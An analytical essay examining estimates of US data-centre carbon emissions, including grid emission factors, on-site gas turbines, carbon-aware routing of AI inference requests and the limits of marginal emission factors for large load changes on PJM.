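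Using the smallest area does not always give the best estimate, as Oregon shows. The preprint lists Portland General Electric as the main supplier of the state's data centres and gives 875 g/kWh for the utility's area. The state's overall factor is only 585 g/kWh, so many of the sites must be in cleaner areas. If an analyst assigned all of Oregon's data centres to Portland General, their estimated emissions would be 13.4 million tonnes, 2.4 times the 5.6 million tonnes calculated from the US average for the same electricity use.

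Small areas usually trade a lot of power with their neighbours, so leaving out imports can badly distort their emission factors. Large areas are less affected, but their factors average over places whose power supplies are largely unrelated. Texas is one of the easier cases because most of the state is on its own grid, which has only weak links to the rest of the country.

Emission factors also jump at the boundaries between grid regions. A data centre just inside MISO would have a factor 19% higher than one just inside PJM, even if they were a few kilometres apart and power flowed freely between the two regions. A method that traces imports, like the one Electricity Maps uses, would reduce this jump.

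### A carbon factor that doesn't fit the fuel mix

There is a bigger problem with the 548 g/kWh. Guidi and colleagues also report which fuels supplied the data centres: 56% of the electricity came from fossil fuels, including 16% from coal. Almost all of the remaining 40% of fossil power must be gas. Suppose that coal plants emit 1,000 g/kWh and gas plants 400, which are ordinary values for direct emissions. The average should then be:

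0.16 × 1,000 + 0.40 × 400 = 320 g/kWh

This estimate is far below the reported 548 g/kWh and also below the US average. To reach 548, the gas plants would have to emit about 970 g/kWh, roughly as much as coal plants. The figure for PJM has the same problem. Its mix in the preprint is a little over 60% fossil, with 19% coal, which gives about 354 g/kWh instead of the reported 576.

The choice of plants can't explain the mismatch between the fuel shares and the carbon factor, because both describe the same plants. If the fuel shares are right, generating the 192.6 TWh caused about 62 million tonnes of emissions, and the figures no longer support the claim that data centres use unusually carbon-intensive electricity.

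The regional figures are also hard to reconcile with the national average of 369 g/kWh. All seven grid regions that the preprint lists for the ten highest-emitting states are above that average, and they cover a large part of the country. The preprint's figures for the coal-heavy regions around Colorado, Kansas, Missouri and Wyoming are higher still. Electricity in the rest of the country would have to be extremely clean to bring the average down to that level. The researchers took the national average from a different source, so any error that raised all of their regional figures would also have made data centres' electricity appear more carbon-intensive relative to the national average. A fairer test would apply the same calculation to all US electricity.

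The preprint's claim that about 95% of data centres are in areas with dirtier electricity than the national average has the same weakness. The 95% must include most of California's 248 sites, although the carbon intensity of the state's main grid region is only 5 g/kWh above the average.

Guidi and colleagues also tried a second method, using marginal emission rates from WattTime, and got a similar total of 101.2 million tonnes. This agreement doesn't confirm the average factor, because marginal rates measure the emissions caused by additional demand rather than the average emissions per unit of electricity.

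### The 403 largest sites

The Harvard group published its newer study in *Nature Sustainability* on 16 November 2026. It covers 403 "hyperscale" data centres, the very large sites that serve cloud and AI companies, from May 2024 to April 2025. *America’s biggest data centers use as much power as entire countries* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the researchers identified the sites from satellite images and again assigned each site emissions from the power plants in its regional grid.

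The main results appear in EconoTimes' *Study Ties U.S. Data Centers to 25.7 Million Metric Tons of CO2* (2026). The sites used 82 TWh, or 1.8% of US electricity, and caused 25.7 million tonnes of CO2. Depending on how heavily the sites ran, electricity use could be anywhere from 68 to 99 TWh and emissions from 21 to 31 million tonnes. The implied carbon factor is:

25.7 million tonnes ÷ 82 TWh ≈ 313 g/kWh

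EconoTimes reports the study's carbon intensity figure as 314 g/kWh, compared with a US average of 348. Both ends of the range also imply about 310 g/kWh, so the range reflects uncertainty about electricity use and almost none about carbon intensity, which differs greatly between the two studies.

| | 2024 preprint | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | 2,132 of all sizes | 403 very large |
| Electricity | 192.6 TWh | 82 TWh |
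| Fossil share | 56% | 54% |
| Coal share | 16% | 15% |
| Carbon factor | 548 g/kWh | 314 g/kWh |
| US average used | 369 g/kWh | 348 g/kWh |
| Compared with US average | 48% higher | 10% lower |

The earlier factor is 75% higher than the later one, although the fuel shares are nearly the same. No press account explains the difference. The new study counts only CO2 while the preprint counts CO2-equivalent, but the other gases add very little to a power plant's direct emissions.

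The choice of sites doesn't seem to explain the gap either. According to EconoTimes, Virginia, Oregon, Ohio and Iowa account for more than half of the electricity in the new study. In the preprint, data centres in these four states average 587 g/kWh, higher than the national figure of 548. If the preprint's factors were right, the remaining sites in the new study would have to run on almost carbon-free power to bring the average down to 313.

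The newer factor does fit its fuel mix. With 15% coal and 38% gas, the same rough calculation gives 302 g/kWh, close to the reported 314. The newer figure is therefore the better average for large US data centres. Applied to the preprint's 192.6 TWh, it gives about 60 million tonnes, which is about 45 million tonnes less than the older factor gives, a difference larger than the 403 sites' total emissions.

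Kobie (2026), in *US hyperscale data centers use more energy than Denmark*, wrote that hyperscale sites emit three times as much as previously estimated. That estimate was for 2018, so much of the increase is probably real growth, although some of the coverage, including Kobie's, made the new total sound like a correction of earlier research. The outside experts quoted by Borenstein and McDermott (2026), in *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution*, found the results realistic and thought modelling was reasonable when companies disclose so little.

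Neither Harvard study isolates AI. The 403 sites also store photos, run company software and stream video, and the available records don't separate these uses from AI at each site.

### Location and growth

If grids differ this much, companies could in principle cut emissions by building data centres in cleaner places. The estimated reduction depends on whether one considers the sites they are planning or the best sites they could choose.

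Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues used a commercial database of 5,105 existing and announced US data centre campuses and assigned each a carbon factor for one of 13 regions. They then split the change in total emissions into a "scale" effect, from using more electricity, and a "composition" effect, from shifts in where data centres use it.

Suppose data centres use 100 TWh, half in a region at 300 g/kWh and half in one at 600, and emit 45 million tonnes. Later they use 300 TWh, with 60% in the cleaner region, and emit 126 million. The increase of 81 million tonnes breaks down as follows:

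scale: 200 TWh more × 435 g/kWh (the average factor with 55% in the cleaner region) = +87 million tonnes

composition: 200 TWh (the average total) × 30 g/kWh less = −6 million tonnes

In the real data, too, scale matters far more than location. Between 2010 and 2025, shifts in location reduced carbon emissions by 4%. Scale accounts for about 97% of the projected increase from 2024 to 2030, and location for 3%. The average capacity of new data centres rises from 21 MW for those that opened in 2010–2023 to around 100 MW for 2024–2030, and annual emissions per new site rise from 69,000 to 283,000 tons. Emissions per unit of capacity show no clear trend.

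The projection counts every announced project, which would raise data centres' electricity use to 2,086 TWh in 2030. The researchers call this an outer bound, and it is far above the 606 TWh that the consultancy McKinsey projects. With slower growth, the same change in location would explain a slightly larger part of the increase, but I estimate only about 5% at 606 TWh.

Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues conclude that policies to encourage data centres to locate elsewhere would do little for total emissions, but their 3% figure doesn't support a conclusion that strong. It shows that companies plan to build in places about as dirty as the ones they already use. It doesn't measure how much emissions would fall if they built in cleaner places. In the example above, location reduced emissions by only 6 million tonnes, but putting all 300 TWh in the cleaner region would have resulted in 90 million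 tonnes instead of 126 million. The study also keeps each region's 2023 emission factor fixed. These are marginal factors, which apply to small changes in demand and may not hold for a build-out this large.

A Cornell-led study, *Environmental impact and net-zero pathways for sustainable artificial intelligence servers* (Xiao, Fuso Nerini and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to testing what better siting could achieve. It projects the emissions of AI servers in the United States from 2024 to 2030. It starts with forecasts of how many AI chips manufacturers can make and spreads the servers across states in the same proportions as today's large data centres.

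| Scenario | Electricity per year | Emissions per year | Implied carbon factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 147.3 TWh | 24.0 million tonnes | 163 g/kWh |
| Middle | 174.1 TWh | 26.8 million tonnes | 154 g/kWh |
| Highest | 244.9 TWh | 44.1 million tonnes | 180 g/kWh |

From the lowest scenario to the highest, electricity use rises by 66% and emissions by 84%, so growth again accounts for most of the difference. To isolate the effect of location, the researchers moved the middle scenario's servers to the 25%, 50% or 75% of grid areas with the lowest projected carbon or water footprint. Texas has the most areas that do well on both. The West Coast and New England are good for carbon but worse for water, because reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams lose a lot of water to evaporation.

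Xiao and colleagues estimate that the best practices together could cut emissions by up to 73%. More efficient cooling and better use of servers would save only about 11%, so nearly all of the rest has to come from cleaner locations and a cleaner grid. This is a much more hopeful result for siting than the 3%. The two results are compatible because companies could cut emissions a lot by choosing cleaner grids, but mostly aren't doing so in their announced plans.

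The Cornell totals are probably too low. Their implied emission factors are about half the 313 g/kWh in the newer Harvard study, because they come from a grid model that projects much cleaner power by 2030. That model assumes the clean energy support in the Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 law whose wind and solar tax credits Congress cut back in 2025. At 313 g/kWh, emissions in the middle scenario would be 54 million tonnes a year instead of 27 million.

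### Data centres that burn their own gas

All of these studies assume that a data centre takes its electricity from the grid. Some new AI data centres have on-site gas turbines, often because a grid connection would take years. The regional average carbon intensity is calculated from power plants that don't supply these sites.

A gas generator's direct carbon factor is about 200 g/kWh divided by its efficiency. The efficiencies below are typical engineering values.

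| Generator | Heat turned into electricity | Direct carbon factor |
|---|---|---|
| Simple-cycle turbine | 30–40% | 500–670 g/kWh |
| Gas engine | 40–48% | 420–500 g/kWh |
| Combined-cycle plant | 55–60% | 330–360 g/kWh |

A simple-cycle turbine releases its hot exhaust, while a combined-cycle plant uses the exhaust to make steam for a second turbine but takes longer to build. On-site generators also tend to be less efficient below full power, and they often run that way because a data centre needs spare generators in case one fails.

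A site that uses 100 MW around the clock consumes 876 GWh a year. Using a grid factor of 313 g/kWh, an analyst would estimate its emissions at 274,000 tonnes of CO2. If the site runs on simple-cycle turbines with an efficiency of 35%, it emits about 500,000 tonnes. If it runs on a combined-cycle plant, the grid factor would be nearly right, but only by coincidence. The error would be many times larger on a very clean grid, while on a coal-heavy grid the turbines might even emit less per kWh than the grid average.

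An inventory like the Harvard ones could therefore assign such a site's electricity to grid plants that didn't generate it, and could miss the turbines if they weren't in the plant database. To avoid these errors, researchers need to know how much of each site's electricity comes from its own generators and apply the grid factor only to the remainder.

If a data centre company runs its own on-site gas turbines, the emissions from its electricity move from Scope 2 to Scope 1 in its accounts. If another firm owns the turbines and sells the power to the data centre, the emissions stay in the data centre company's Scope 2 but are calculated with the turbines' emission factor instead of the grid's.

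The change matters because energy certificates apply only to purchased energy. If the 100 MW site used grid power, its owner could buy enough certificates to report zero market-based emissions. Certificates can't reduce the 500,000 tonnes of Scope 1 emissions. The change would also cut the site's Scope 2 figure to zero, so anyone who looked only at Scope 2 would see a large improvement.

On-site gas could be common enough to affect national estimates. The figures in *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* imply that roughly 22% of planned US data centre capacity would run on gas burned on site. If all of it used simple-cycle turbines at 571 g/kWh and the rest used grid power at 313 g/kWh, the average would be about 370 g/kWh, 18% above the grid factor. The true effect could be smaller, since some sites will use more efficient plants or keep their turbines mainly for backup.

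The hundreds of huge data centres that technology companies are building, along with gas-fired plants to run them, could still cause hundreds of millions of tons of emissions in the coming years, according to *Greenhouse emissions expected to surge from gas-powered AI data centers* (Feldscher, 2026). 100 million tonnes is almost four times the annual emissions of the 403 sites. Simple-cycle turbines at 571 g/kWh would emit that much if they supplied 20 GW continuously for a year.

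## Routing AI requests by marginal emissions

A company with servers on several grids can use cleaner electricity without building anything new by sending each request to a site where an extra kilowatt-hour causes little CO2. Solyx AI, a Miami company that sells software for routing AI requests between data centres, tried this in 2026. In a two-day trial on real servers, emissions fell by 1.45%. In a simulation of a full year across 19 US grid regions, they fell by 23% to 51%, depending on the routing policy.

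Both results come from *Routing LLM Inference to the Cleanest Grid in Real Time* (Bernhard and Yardimci, 2026). Solyx has applied for patents on the routing method and licensed the carbon data from WattTime, whose staff reviewed the manuscript, so both organizations have an interest in a large saving. The reporting is still fairly candid, and the paper presents its 51% figure as an upper bound.

The router uses marginal factors because moving a request changes demand on two grids. WattTime's marginal factors, in pounds of CO2 per MWh, can be high even where average factors are low. WattTime's *SIGNAL* gives the example of Sweden, where most electricity is very clean. If demand there rises, Sweden has less hydropower to export and its neighbours burn more fossil fuel, so its marginal factor is high. A router that used marginal factors might therefore avoid Sweden, even though average factors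 would favour it.

### The routing rule

Solyx's ordinary router gives each site a weight based on how busy it is. Bernhard and Katla (2026), in *Solyx AI Grid*, list ten signals that go into the weight, including queue length, memory use and network delay. The carbon version multiplies each site's weight by:

multiplier = 1 − w × intensity

Intensity is the region's carbon factor rescaled to between 0 and 1, and w sets how strongly carbon affects routing. When w = 0, every multiplier is 1, so the router ignores carbon.

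Suppose two equally busy sites have intensities of 0.5 and 0.9. At w = 1, their multipliers are 0.5 and 0.1, so the cleaner site gets 83% of the requests. At w = 0.25, the multipliers are 0.875 and 0.775, so the cleaner site gets 53%. If the cleaner site fills up, its weight falls and more requests go to the dirtier one.

When a region's carbon data were missing, the router set the multiplier to 1 by default, which treated the region as if it had zero emissions. Bernhard and Yardimci now recommend ignoring carbon for that routing decision instead.

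### Energy and carbon for each request

Solyx estimated the energy used by each request rather than metering it. Before the trial, it ran each type of AI chip at different loads and recorded the power with DCGM, Nvidia's monitoring software. It used these readings to fit a curve of energy per output token against the number of simultaneous requests, then used the curve to assign energy to each request. This is better than assuming that a chip always draws its rated power, but it covers only the AI chips and leaves out cooling, networking and hardware manufacturing.

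The router has to choose a site using a forecast of the marginal factor. Bernhard and Yardimci later recalculated each request's emissions using WattTime's historical factor for the five minutes in which it ran, a step they call settlement. Suppose the router sends a 1 Wh request to Arizona because the forecast is 800 lb/MWh there and 1,000 in Virginia, giving expected emissions of 0.36 g. If the historical factor turns out to be 1,100 in Arizona and 1,000 in Virginia, the settled figure is 0.50 g, compared with 0.45 g if the request had run in Virginia.

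The historical factor is an estimate that can be revised. According to its *Release Notes*, WattTime fixed a bug in August 2026 and reissued its North American data for 1 April to 12 August. The simulated year ended on 6 July 2026, so WattTime has since revised just over three months of the data used in the simulation. WattTime describes the effect as subtle in most regions.

### Two days between Arizona and Virginia

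The live trial used two Nvidia A100 chips, one in Arizona and one in Ashburn, Virginia. For about 48 hours, Solyx sent them a synthetic stream of single questions, conversations and long documents, all for the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. It handled about 1.96 million request-turns, counting each turn of a conversation separately, without a dispatch error.

Solyx randomly divided the requests among five routing policies that ran at the same time. One alternated between the sites, one was the ordinary router, and three used carbon weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The ordinary router sent 56% of its requests to Arizona, the cleaner site, while the three carbon policies sent 57%, 58% and 63%.

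The strongest carbon policy had 1.45% lower emissions per request than the ordinary router. Its 95th-percentile latency, the response time that 95% of requests stay within, was 11.7% higher, at 20.9 seconds instead of 18.7. Both times are very long because Solyx deliberately overloaded the chips.

The saving was only 1.45% partly because the two grids had similar marginal emissions. If a request used the same energy at both sites, Arizona's marginal emissions factor must have been about a fifth lower than Virginia's for moving seven percentage points of the traffic to save that much. Even sending every request to Arizona would then have saved only about 9%, and one chip couldn't have handled them all.

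The trial can't establish a general saving because it covered only one pair of grids for two days, in a week with little curtailment. Its almost two million request-turns all ran under the same weather and drew on the same few power plants, so for carbon the effective sample size is closer to the number of days than the number of request-turns.

The five policies also shared the same two chips. When the carbon policies filled Arizona's queue, the ordinary router would have sent more of its requests to Virginia. This may have raised the ordinary router's emissions and made the carbon policies look better by comparison. The latency comparison has the same problem, because a request from any policy could have to wait behind requests from the others. The trial still shows that a carbon signal can be used to move real traffic without breaking the service.

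### Why a percentile picks the wrong city

Solyx also ran a shorter trial with newer H100 chips in Dallas and Atlanta, which exposed a mistake in the carbon signal. The router was using WattTime's signal index, which runs from 0 to 100. WattTime defines the index as the percentile of a region's current marginal factor among that region's forecasts for the next 24 hours. The index is useful for deciding when to run a job in one place, but it can't show which of two places is cleaner.

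At one point the marginal emissions rate was 1,253 lb/MWh in Dallas and 1,330 lb/MWh in Atlanta, or about 568 and 603 g/kWh. Dallas was cleaner but had the higher percentile, because the percentile compares each region's rate with its own history. The rate in Dallas has ranged from about 0 to 1,389 lb/MWh, so 1,253 is high there. Atlanta's has ranged only from about 1,135 to 1,390, so 1,330 is less unusual.

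The table shows how this affects the routing rule at w = 1 if both sites are equally busy. The first row uses each factor's position between its region's historical minimum and maximum as a rough stand-in for the percentile. The second divides both factors by an assumed common scale of 2,000 lb/MWh.

| Intensity based on | Dallas | Atlanta | Dallas's share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the region's own range | 0.90 | 0.76 | 29% |
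| Absolute factor | 0.63 | 0.67 | 53% |

A request sent to Atlanta by mistake would emit only 6% more than in Dallas, but the error can be much larger. Suppose Dallas's marginal factor is 600 lb/MWh and will fall to zero later that day, while Atlanta's is at its minimum of 1,135. Atlanta's index is 0, so the router sends the request there, although Atlanta's marginal factor is almost twice as high as Dallas's.

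Solyx fixed the problem by switching to absolute emissions factors. Other developers could easily run into the same problem, because WattTime provides its index for free in every region but charges for most of the absolute factors.

### A simulated year across 19 regions

To estimate the saving over a longer period, Bernhard and Yardimci simulated a synthetic workload across 19 regions, from California to New York and Florida, using hourly marginal emissions factors from July 2025 to July 2026. The baseline spread requests evenly among the regions.

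The mild policy used the same multiplier as the live router, with w = 1. The aggressive policy sent requests to the region with the lowest factor until that region had half of the total, then to the region with the next-lowest factor. The replay kept 40% of the load in the region where each conversation began, except where otherwise shown in the table.

| Policy | Reduction in emissions |
|---|---|
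| Mild | 22.7% |
| Aggressive | 50.9% |
| Aggressive, with all requests free to move | 54.0% |
| Same, but using only annual average factors | 31.6% |
| Aggressive, with no credit for curtailed power | about 34% |

The 31.6% saving comes from fixed differences between regions. Updating the choice of region every hour adds 22.4 percentage points, for a total saving of 54.0%. About 60% of that total can therefore be achieved with a list of each region's average marginal emissions factor for the year, without a live signal.

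The hourly part is also much harder to get. Because each region can take half of the requests, the aggressive policy uses only two regions at a time, but the pair keeps changing. To keep all 19 regions ready, the company would need enough servers for 9.5 times its total demand (19 × 0.5). With annual averages, the same two regions take all the requests all year, so the company needs no spare servers for routing. A company that followed the fixed part would in effect be choosing two sites, although Bernhard and Yardimci describe it as a matter of allocation and not of where to build.

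The 22.7% is a better guide for an operator, but it is still optimistic because both policies used each hour's historical factor in advance, whereas a real router depends on forecasts. The 95% confidence interval for the aggressive policy, 48.5% to 53.3%, reflects only uncertainty from the hours and days sampled, not from the choice of regions, the spare capacity or errors in WattTime's model.

The replay also omits the energy used to reprocess a conversation's history after a move. Zhang and colleagues found that 40.3% of requests in a set of real chatbot conversations carried at least 4,000 tokens of history, enough for a move to roughly triple the energy used. Tying conversations to a region avoids some of this reprocessing, but the replay tied only 40% of its load, while about 78% of the request-turns in the live trial belonged to conversations.

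Topcu and colleagues independently tested the aggressive approach by simulating 16 data centres around the world, using average emission factors. They sent each request to the site with the lowest carbon intensity among those expected to answer in time. They treat this as Solyx's method, though it is closer to the replay's aggressive policy than to the live multiplier. At moderate load, it saved about as much carbon as more careful schedulers, but it missed latency targets for up to 6.9% of requests to two small models and 44.8% of requests to a larger model, Mixtral 8x7B.

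A scheduler that limited how many requests each site received achieved higher savings and missed only 1.3% of the targets for Mixtral. When the whole system was busy, the best savings under any policy fell to between 32% and 38% because the clean sites filled up. Carbon-based routing therefore works best for a company with spare servers.

### How much credit curtailed power deserves

WattTime sets the marginal factor to zero during curtailment, when an extra server can run on power that would otherwise be wasted. In the replay, 73% to 91% of midday values in northern California were zero. These hours greatly affected the result. The aggressive policy saved 63.7% in spring and 69.4% at the daily peak in solar output.

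The number of zeros depends on how WattTime models curtailment, and WattTime changed its model a few months before the study. The old model reduced the factor in proportion to the probability of curtailment, while the new one counts curtailment either fully or not at all (Koebrich, McGinn and Hancock, 2026, *New North America Data Models Released to WattTime API*). If gas would otherwise set the factor at 1,000 lb/MWh and the probability of curtailment is 70%, the old model gives 300 lb/MWh, and the new one gives zero if it counts curtailment.

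The new version also detects curtailment in 25 more regions by inferring it from electricity prices. In one of WattTime's standard simulations, the potential saving from shifting demand rose by about 25% on average. Some of this increase is probably real, because the old model missed wasted power in those regions. But if a router always picks the lowest estimated emissions rate, any model change that adds zeros will raise its calculated savings, whether or not the grid itself has changed.

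Bernhard and Yardimci tested this by replacing each zero with the region's median non-zero factor. The aggressive policy's saving fell from 51% to about 34%. They also tried deleting the zero hours, which gave a saving of 24.5%, but this removes the sunniest hours, so the result doesn't measure the saving over a full year. They report no such test for the mild policy, so its 22.7% saving may also depend heavily on curtailed power.

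The actual figure could fall below 34%, because once a data centre has used up the surplus power, the next plant to respond may be dirtier than the region's median. Wiesner and Kao (2025) point out in *Moving Beyond Marginal Carbon Intensity* that marginal factors don't show this risk. They also consider these factors unsuitable for carbon accounting and would prefer grid operators to publish how much surplus power is available.

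California already publishes such data. Its grid operator, CAISO (2024), reported 730,270 MWh of curtailed wind and solar power in March 2024, an average of about 980 MW over the month. That is more than enough for two chips or an ordinary data centre, but several very large AI sites could use it all. Congested power lines also prevent some of the surplus from reaching data centres elsewhere in the region. *Locational Marginal Emissions for Carbon-Aware Data Center Operations in Large-Scale Power Grids* (2025) cites research in which shifting data-centre demand barely changed emissions or raised them.

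### Empty servers on clean grids

Routing a request to a region with a low carbon factor doesn't help much if the server there is handling few other requests. In Solyx's measurements, an H100 used 3.37 joules per output token at low load and 0.104 at full load, a 32-fold difference. For the A100, energy per token fell from 3.51 to 0.123 joules. Energy per token falls because requests processed in a batch share the work of reading the model's parameters from memory.

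Suppose a full H100 runs in Atlanta at 603 g/kWh and a nearly empty one runs on a grid at 100 g/kWh. For 1,000 tokens:

full, dirty grid: 104 J = 0.029 Wh, which emits 0.017 g

nearly empty, clean grid: 3,370 J = 0.94 Wh, which emits 0.094 g

The server on the clean grid emits more than five times as much per token as the one in Atlanta. To emit as little, it would need electricity at about 19 g/kWh, which in practice means curtailed power or a grid where the marginal plant is almost carbon-free.

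The thirtyfold difference is near the top of the range other researchers have found. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) reports that larger batches can cut energy per token by a factor of 3 to 5. The saving is smaller with longer prompts. For very short answers, *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) reports that going from 1 to 16 simultaneous requests cut energy per token 6.31-fold with 512 tokens of context but only 1.17-fold with about 4,000. Solyx used a small model and compared the two ends of its load range, so the difference would be smaller for a service with long prompts or moderately busy servers.

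The replay ignored this effect and assumed 0.104 joules per token everywhere, as if every server were nearly full. But the aggressive policy fills two regions and leaves the other 17 with little work, so energy per token would rise in those 17. Bernhard and Yardimci acknowledge that this could raise or lower the percentage saved.

Energy per token can also err in the opposite direction, overstating the energy a request adds, because it is an average. Suppose a server is already on and draws 200 watts with one request and 210 with two. Each request's share is 105 watts, but the second one added only 10. If the empty server on the clean grid has to stay on anyway, sending it a request may therefore cut total emissions even when its energy per token is high. The Solyx method multiplies a marginal carbon factor by an average energy figure, so it can't account for how little power the added request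 draws.

Topcu and colleagues' best scheduler handles the problem more consistently. It counts the energy needed to wake a site's servers as a one-time amount, then adds a smaller amount for each request. It reduced emissions by up to 60% compared with spreading requests evenly. Idle chips and the equipment around them produced 28% to 81% of the remaining emissions, mostly at the dirtier sites. An operator that moves requests to cleaner grids therefore also needs to switch off the servers that those requests no longer use.

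## One-gigawatt load changes on the PJM grid

A marginal factor describes the effect of slightly more or less demand. That is suitable for a router moving single chatbot requests, but a large data-centre campus can change its load by hundreds of megawatts within an hour. Shi and Yan (2026), in *One number per hour is not enough*, tested how well marginal factors work for changes of that size on PJM, the largest US grid operator. For an increase of one gigawatt (1,000 MW), the marginal factor was off by more than 10% in 42% of hours in July 2025 and in 60% to 83% of hours in every other month that year.

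PJM decides which power plants run in a territory that includes northern Virginia, home to the world's largest concentration of data centres. Load changes of a gigawatt or more already happen there. On 22 July 2026, a transmission fault caused data centres in the area to switch about 3.8 GW of load to their own backup power.

PJM's *Emissions* defines marginal emissions as those from producing the last megawatt on the system. PJM publishes a marginal CO2 rate every five minutes for each node, a point where power enters or leaves the network. These local marginal factors can differ from one town to the next, because a congested power line can prevent a distant plant from responding to a change in demand. *Emissions* also warns that a significant change in how plants run could change the marginal rate.

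### A model of PJM's power plants

Shi and Yan listed the fossil-fuel generating units that ran in each month of 2025 and calculated their emission rates from the EPA's hourly records. The January list has 682 units, nearly all of these types:

| Type | Units | Capacity | Median emission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 89 | 39.6 GW | 900 g/kWh |
| Gas, combined-cycle | 191 | 61.2 GW | 380 g/kWh |
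| Gas, simple-cycle turbine | 298 | 27.1 GW | 570 g/kWh |
| Gas, steam | 40 | 6.8 GW | 610 g/kWh |
| Oil | 58 | 3.3 GW | 690 g/kWh |

For each hour, their model raises the output of the units that were running, cheapest first, until they meet the observed demand for fossil power plus the demand of an imaginary campus. Nuclear, hydro, wind and solar plants stay at their observed output. The researchers adjusted each day's gas price until the plants in the model burned as much coal as the real ones did.

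They then raised or lowered the campus's load by 50 MW to 1 GW and calculated a factor for the whole step:

factor for a step = change in emissions ÷ change in load

They compared this with the model's marginal factor, which they calculated in the same way for a step of only 0.1 MW.

### Why one factor fails for a large step

At 9 a.m. on 20 January 2025, the marginal unit in the model was a coal unit that emitted 960 g/kWh. It could raise its output by only 47.5 MW. If the campus increased its load by 100 MW, the next-cheapest unit, a combined-cycle gas unit at 400 g/kWh, had to supply the other 52.5 MW:

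(47.5 × 960 + 52.5 × 400) ÷ 100 ≈ 666 g/kWh

The marginal factor of 960 g/kWh was therefore about 45% too high for this step. It was exactly right for a 100 MW decrease, because the coal unit could reduce its output by the full 100 MW. Increases and decreases can have different factors in the same hour because an increase uses spare capacity in the marginal unit and then in more expensive ones, while a decrease turns down the marginal unit and then cheaper ones.

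If the marginal unit burns gas and the next one burns coal, the marginal factor is too low instead. A data-centre operator can't correct this by adding a constant, because the error changes in size and direction from hour to hour.

The table shows how often the marginal factor was more than 10% off for an increase in load:

| Increase | January | July |
|---|---|---|
| 50 MW | 11% of hours | 9% of hours |
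| 100 MW | 20% | 17% |
| 200 MW | 37% | 24% |
| 300 MW | 50% | 28% |
| 500 MW | 67% | 36% |
| 1 GW | 83% | 42% |

For a 1 GW increase, the median error was 17% to 33% in every month except July, when it was 6%. The July error was lower because of the mix of plants that responded. In winter, coal and combined-cycle gas units, which have very different emission rates, supplied almost all of the increase in roughly equal parts. In July, 30% came from simple-cycle turbines and gas steam units, whose rates lie between those of coal and combined-cycle gas. Errors were more common at night than in the early evening.

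The emissions factor for a 1 GW increase in load differed from the factor for a 1 GW decrease by more than 10% in 43% to 77% of hours, depending on the month. But the monthly averages of the two factors never differed by more than 25 g/kWh. The direction of the change therefore matters to an operator choosing an hour for a large job, but has little effect on an estimate of a month's emissions.

### PJM's published rate at Ashburn

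The 60% to 83% result is for the marginal factor in Shi and Yan's own model. They couldn't test PJM's published rate in the same way, because that would require a model of PJM's network that isn't public. Instead, they compared the range of values in their model with the published rate at a node in Ashburn, Virginia, in January and July 2025.

The model has coal on the margin in 45% to 49% of hours, while PJM's rate at Ashburn is at coal level in only 21% to 28% of five-minute intervals. PJM's rate is also zero or negative about 5% of the time. A negative rate means extra demand lowers total emissions, which can happen when a congested line forces the operator to change which plants run. The model does not represent power lines, so it never produces a negative rate.

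The model probably overstates the emissions from extra demand. PJM's rate at Ashburn averages roughly 505 g/kWh in January and 560 in July if combined-cycle gas intervals count as 380 g/kWh, intermediate ones as 600, coal ones as 900 and negative ones as zero. Shi and Yan's averages for a 100 MW increase are 650 and 690 g/kWh, so the real figures may be about a fifth lower.

It is less clear how the missing power lines affect the 60% to 83% result. Shi and Yan expect errors to be even more common on the real grid, because congestion creates more points at which a different plant has to respond, but they haven't shown this. The model also uses only plants that were already running, whereas PJM could start another plant if it knew about a large increase in advance.

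PJM's published rate also changes quickly. Shi and Yan sorted it into four groups (negative, gas, intermediate and coal) and found that consecutive five-minute intervals were in the same group only 49% of the time in January and 46% in July. If an operator starts a one-hour job because the rate is low, the rate may rise five minutes later.

### The gap between average and marginal emissions

The choice between average and marginal factors affects the estimate more than the size of the load change does. In the model, an extra 100 MW running throughout January causes 48,250 tonnes of CO2 emissions. Under location-based accounting, the campus would report 25,780 tonnes, 47% less. In April the gap reaches 59%, because nuclear and renewable plants lower the average while coal and gas units still respond to extra demand. With the rough averages for PJM's own rate, the gap would be about a third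 in both January and July.

The missing tonnes slightly raise the grid's average factor, so every customer reports a small share of them. Shi and Yan accept the location-based figure as a way of dividing up a grid's emissions, but they want companies to also report the emissions they cause.

### Evidence for marginal factors

The main argument for marginal factors is that a decision should depend on its consequences. Gorka, Rhodes and Roald (2024), in *ElectricityEmissions.jl*, tested this argument on a synthetic grid with 158 generators, loosely based on the southwestern United States. They added four 250 MW data centres, which together used just over 20% of the electricity. Each could raise or lower its load by up to 20% from hour to hour, as long as the four together did the same total work each day.

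The researchers simulated a year of operation in which the data centres followed one of four carbon signals. A local average factor is calculated by tracing power from plants to each node. An adjusted marginal factor is the marginal factor plus or minus a uniform amount each hour, so that all customers' emissions add up to the actual total. The middle two columns use the same signal for accounting as for shifting.

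| Signal followed | Data centres' accounts | Other customers' accounts | Actual grid emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local marginal | −0.90% | −1.00% | −1.00% |
| Adjusted local marginal | −4.62% | +1.20% | +0.03% |
| Grid average | −3.72% | +1.29% | +0.33% |
| Local average | −4.14% | +0.83% | −0.02% |

The grid's emissions clearly fell only when the data centres followed the local marginal factor. When they followed the grid average, the emissions in their own accounts fell by almost 4%, but the grid's total emissions rose. The data centres had mostly moved emissions into other customers' accounts.

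Gorka and colleagues use California on 10 June 2021 to show how this can happen. The average factor was lowest in the late afternoon, but the grid was curtailing much more renewable power earlier in the day. A data centre that scheduled work by the average factor would have moved it away from the hours when more clean power was going unused.

The 1% saving comes from a single artificial grid. In *ElectricityEmissions.jl*, a later set of slides on the same software, Rhodes (2026) stresses that the results are specific to the network, its generators and the incentives for shifting load.

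In *Reducing electric grid emissions using flexible data centers*, Chen, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) from Google and the firm Electric Power Engineers used a much more realistic model. They simulated the main Texas grid for 2023 with nearly 8,900 nodes. They placed a 400 MW data centre at one of two sites and let its load vary between 320 and 480 MW without changing its total daily electricity use. The northern site is in a windy area, and the eastern one has plenty of coal and gas power nearby.

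| Signal followed | CO2 saved per year, northern site | CO2 saved per year, eastern site |
|---|---|---|
| Local electricity price | 20,800 tonnes | 6,300 tonnes |
| Local wind and solar output | 17,800 tonnes | −4,300 tonnes |
| WattTime's marginal factor | 10,200 tonnes | 1,600 tonnes |
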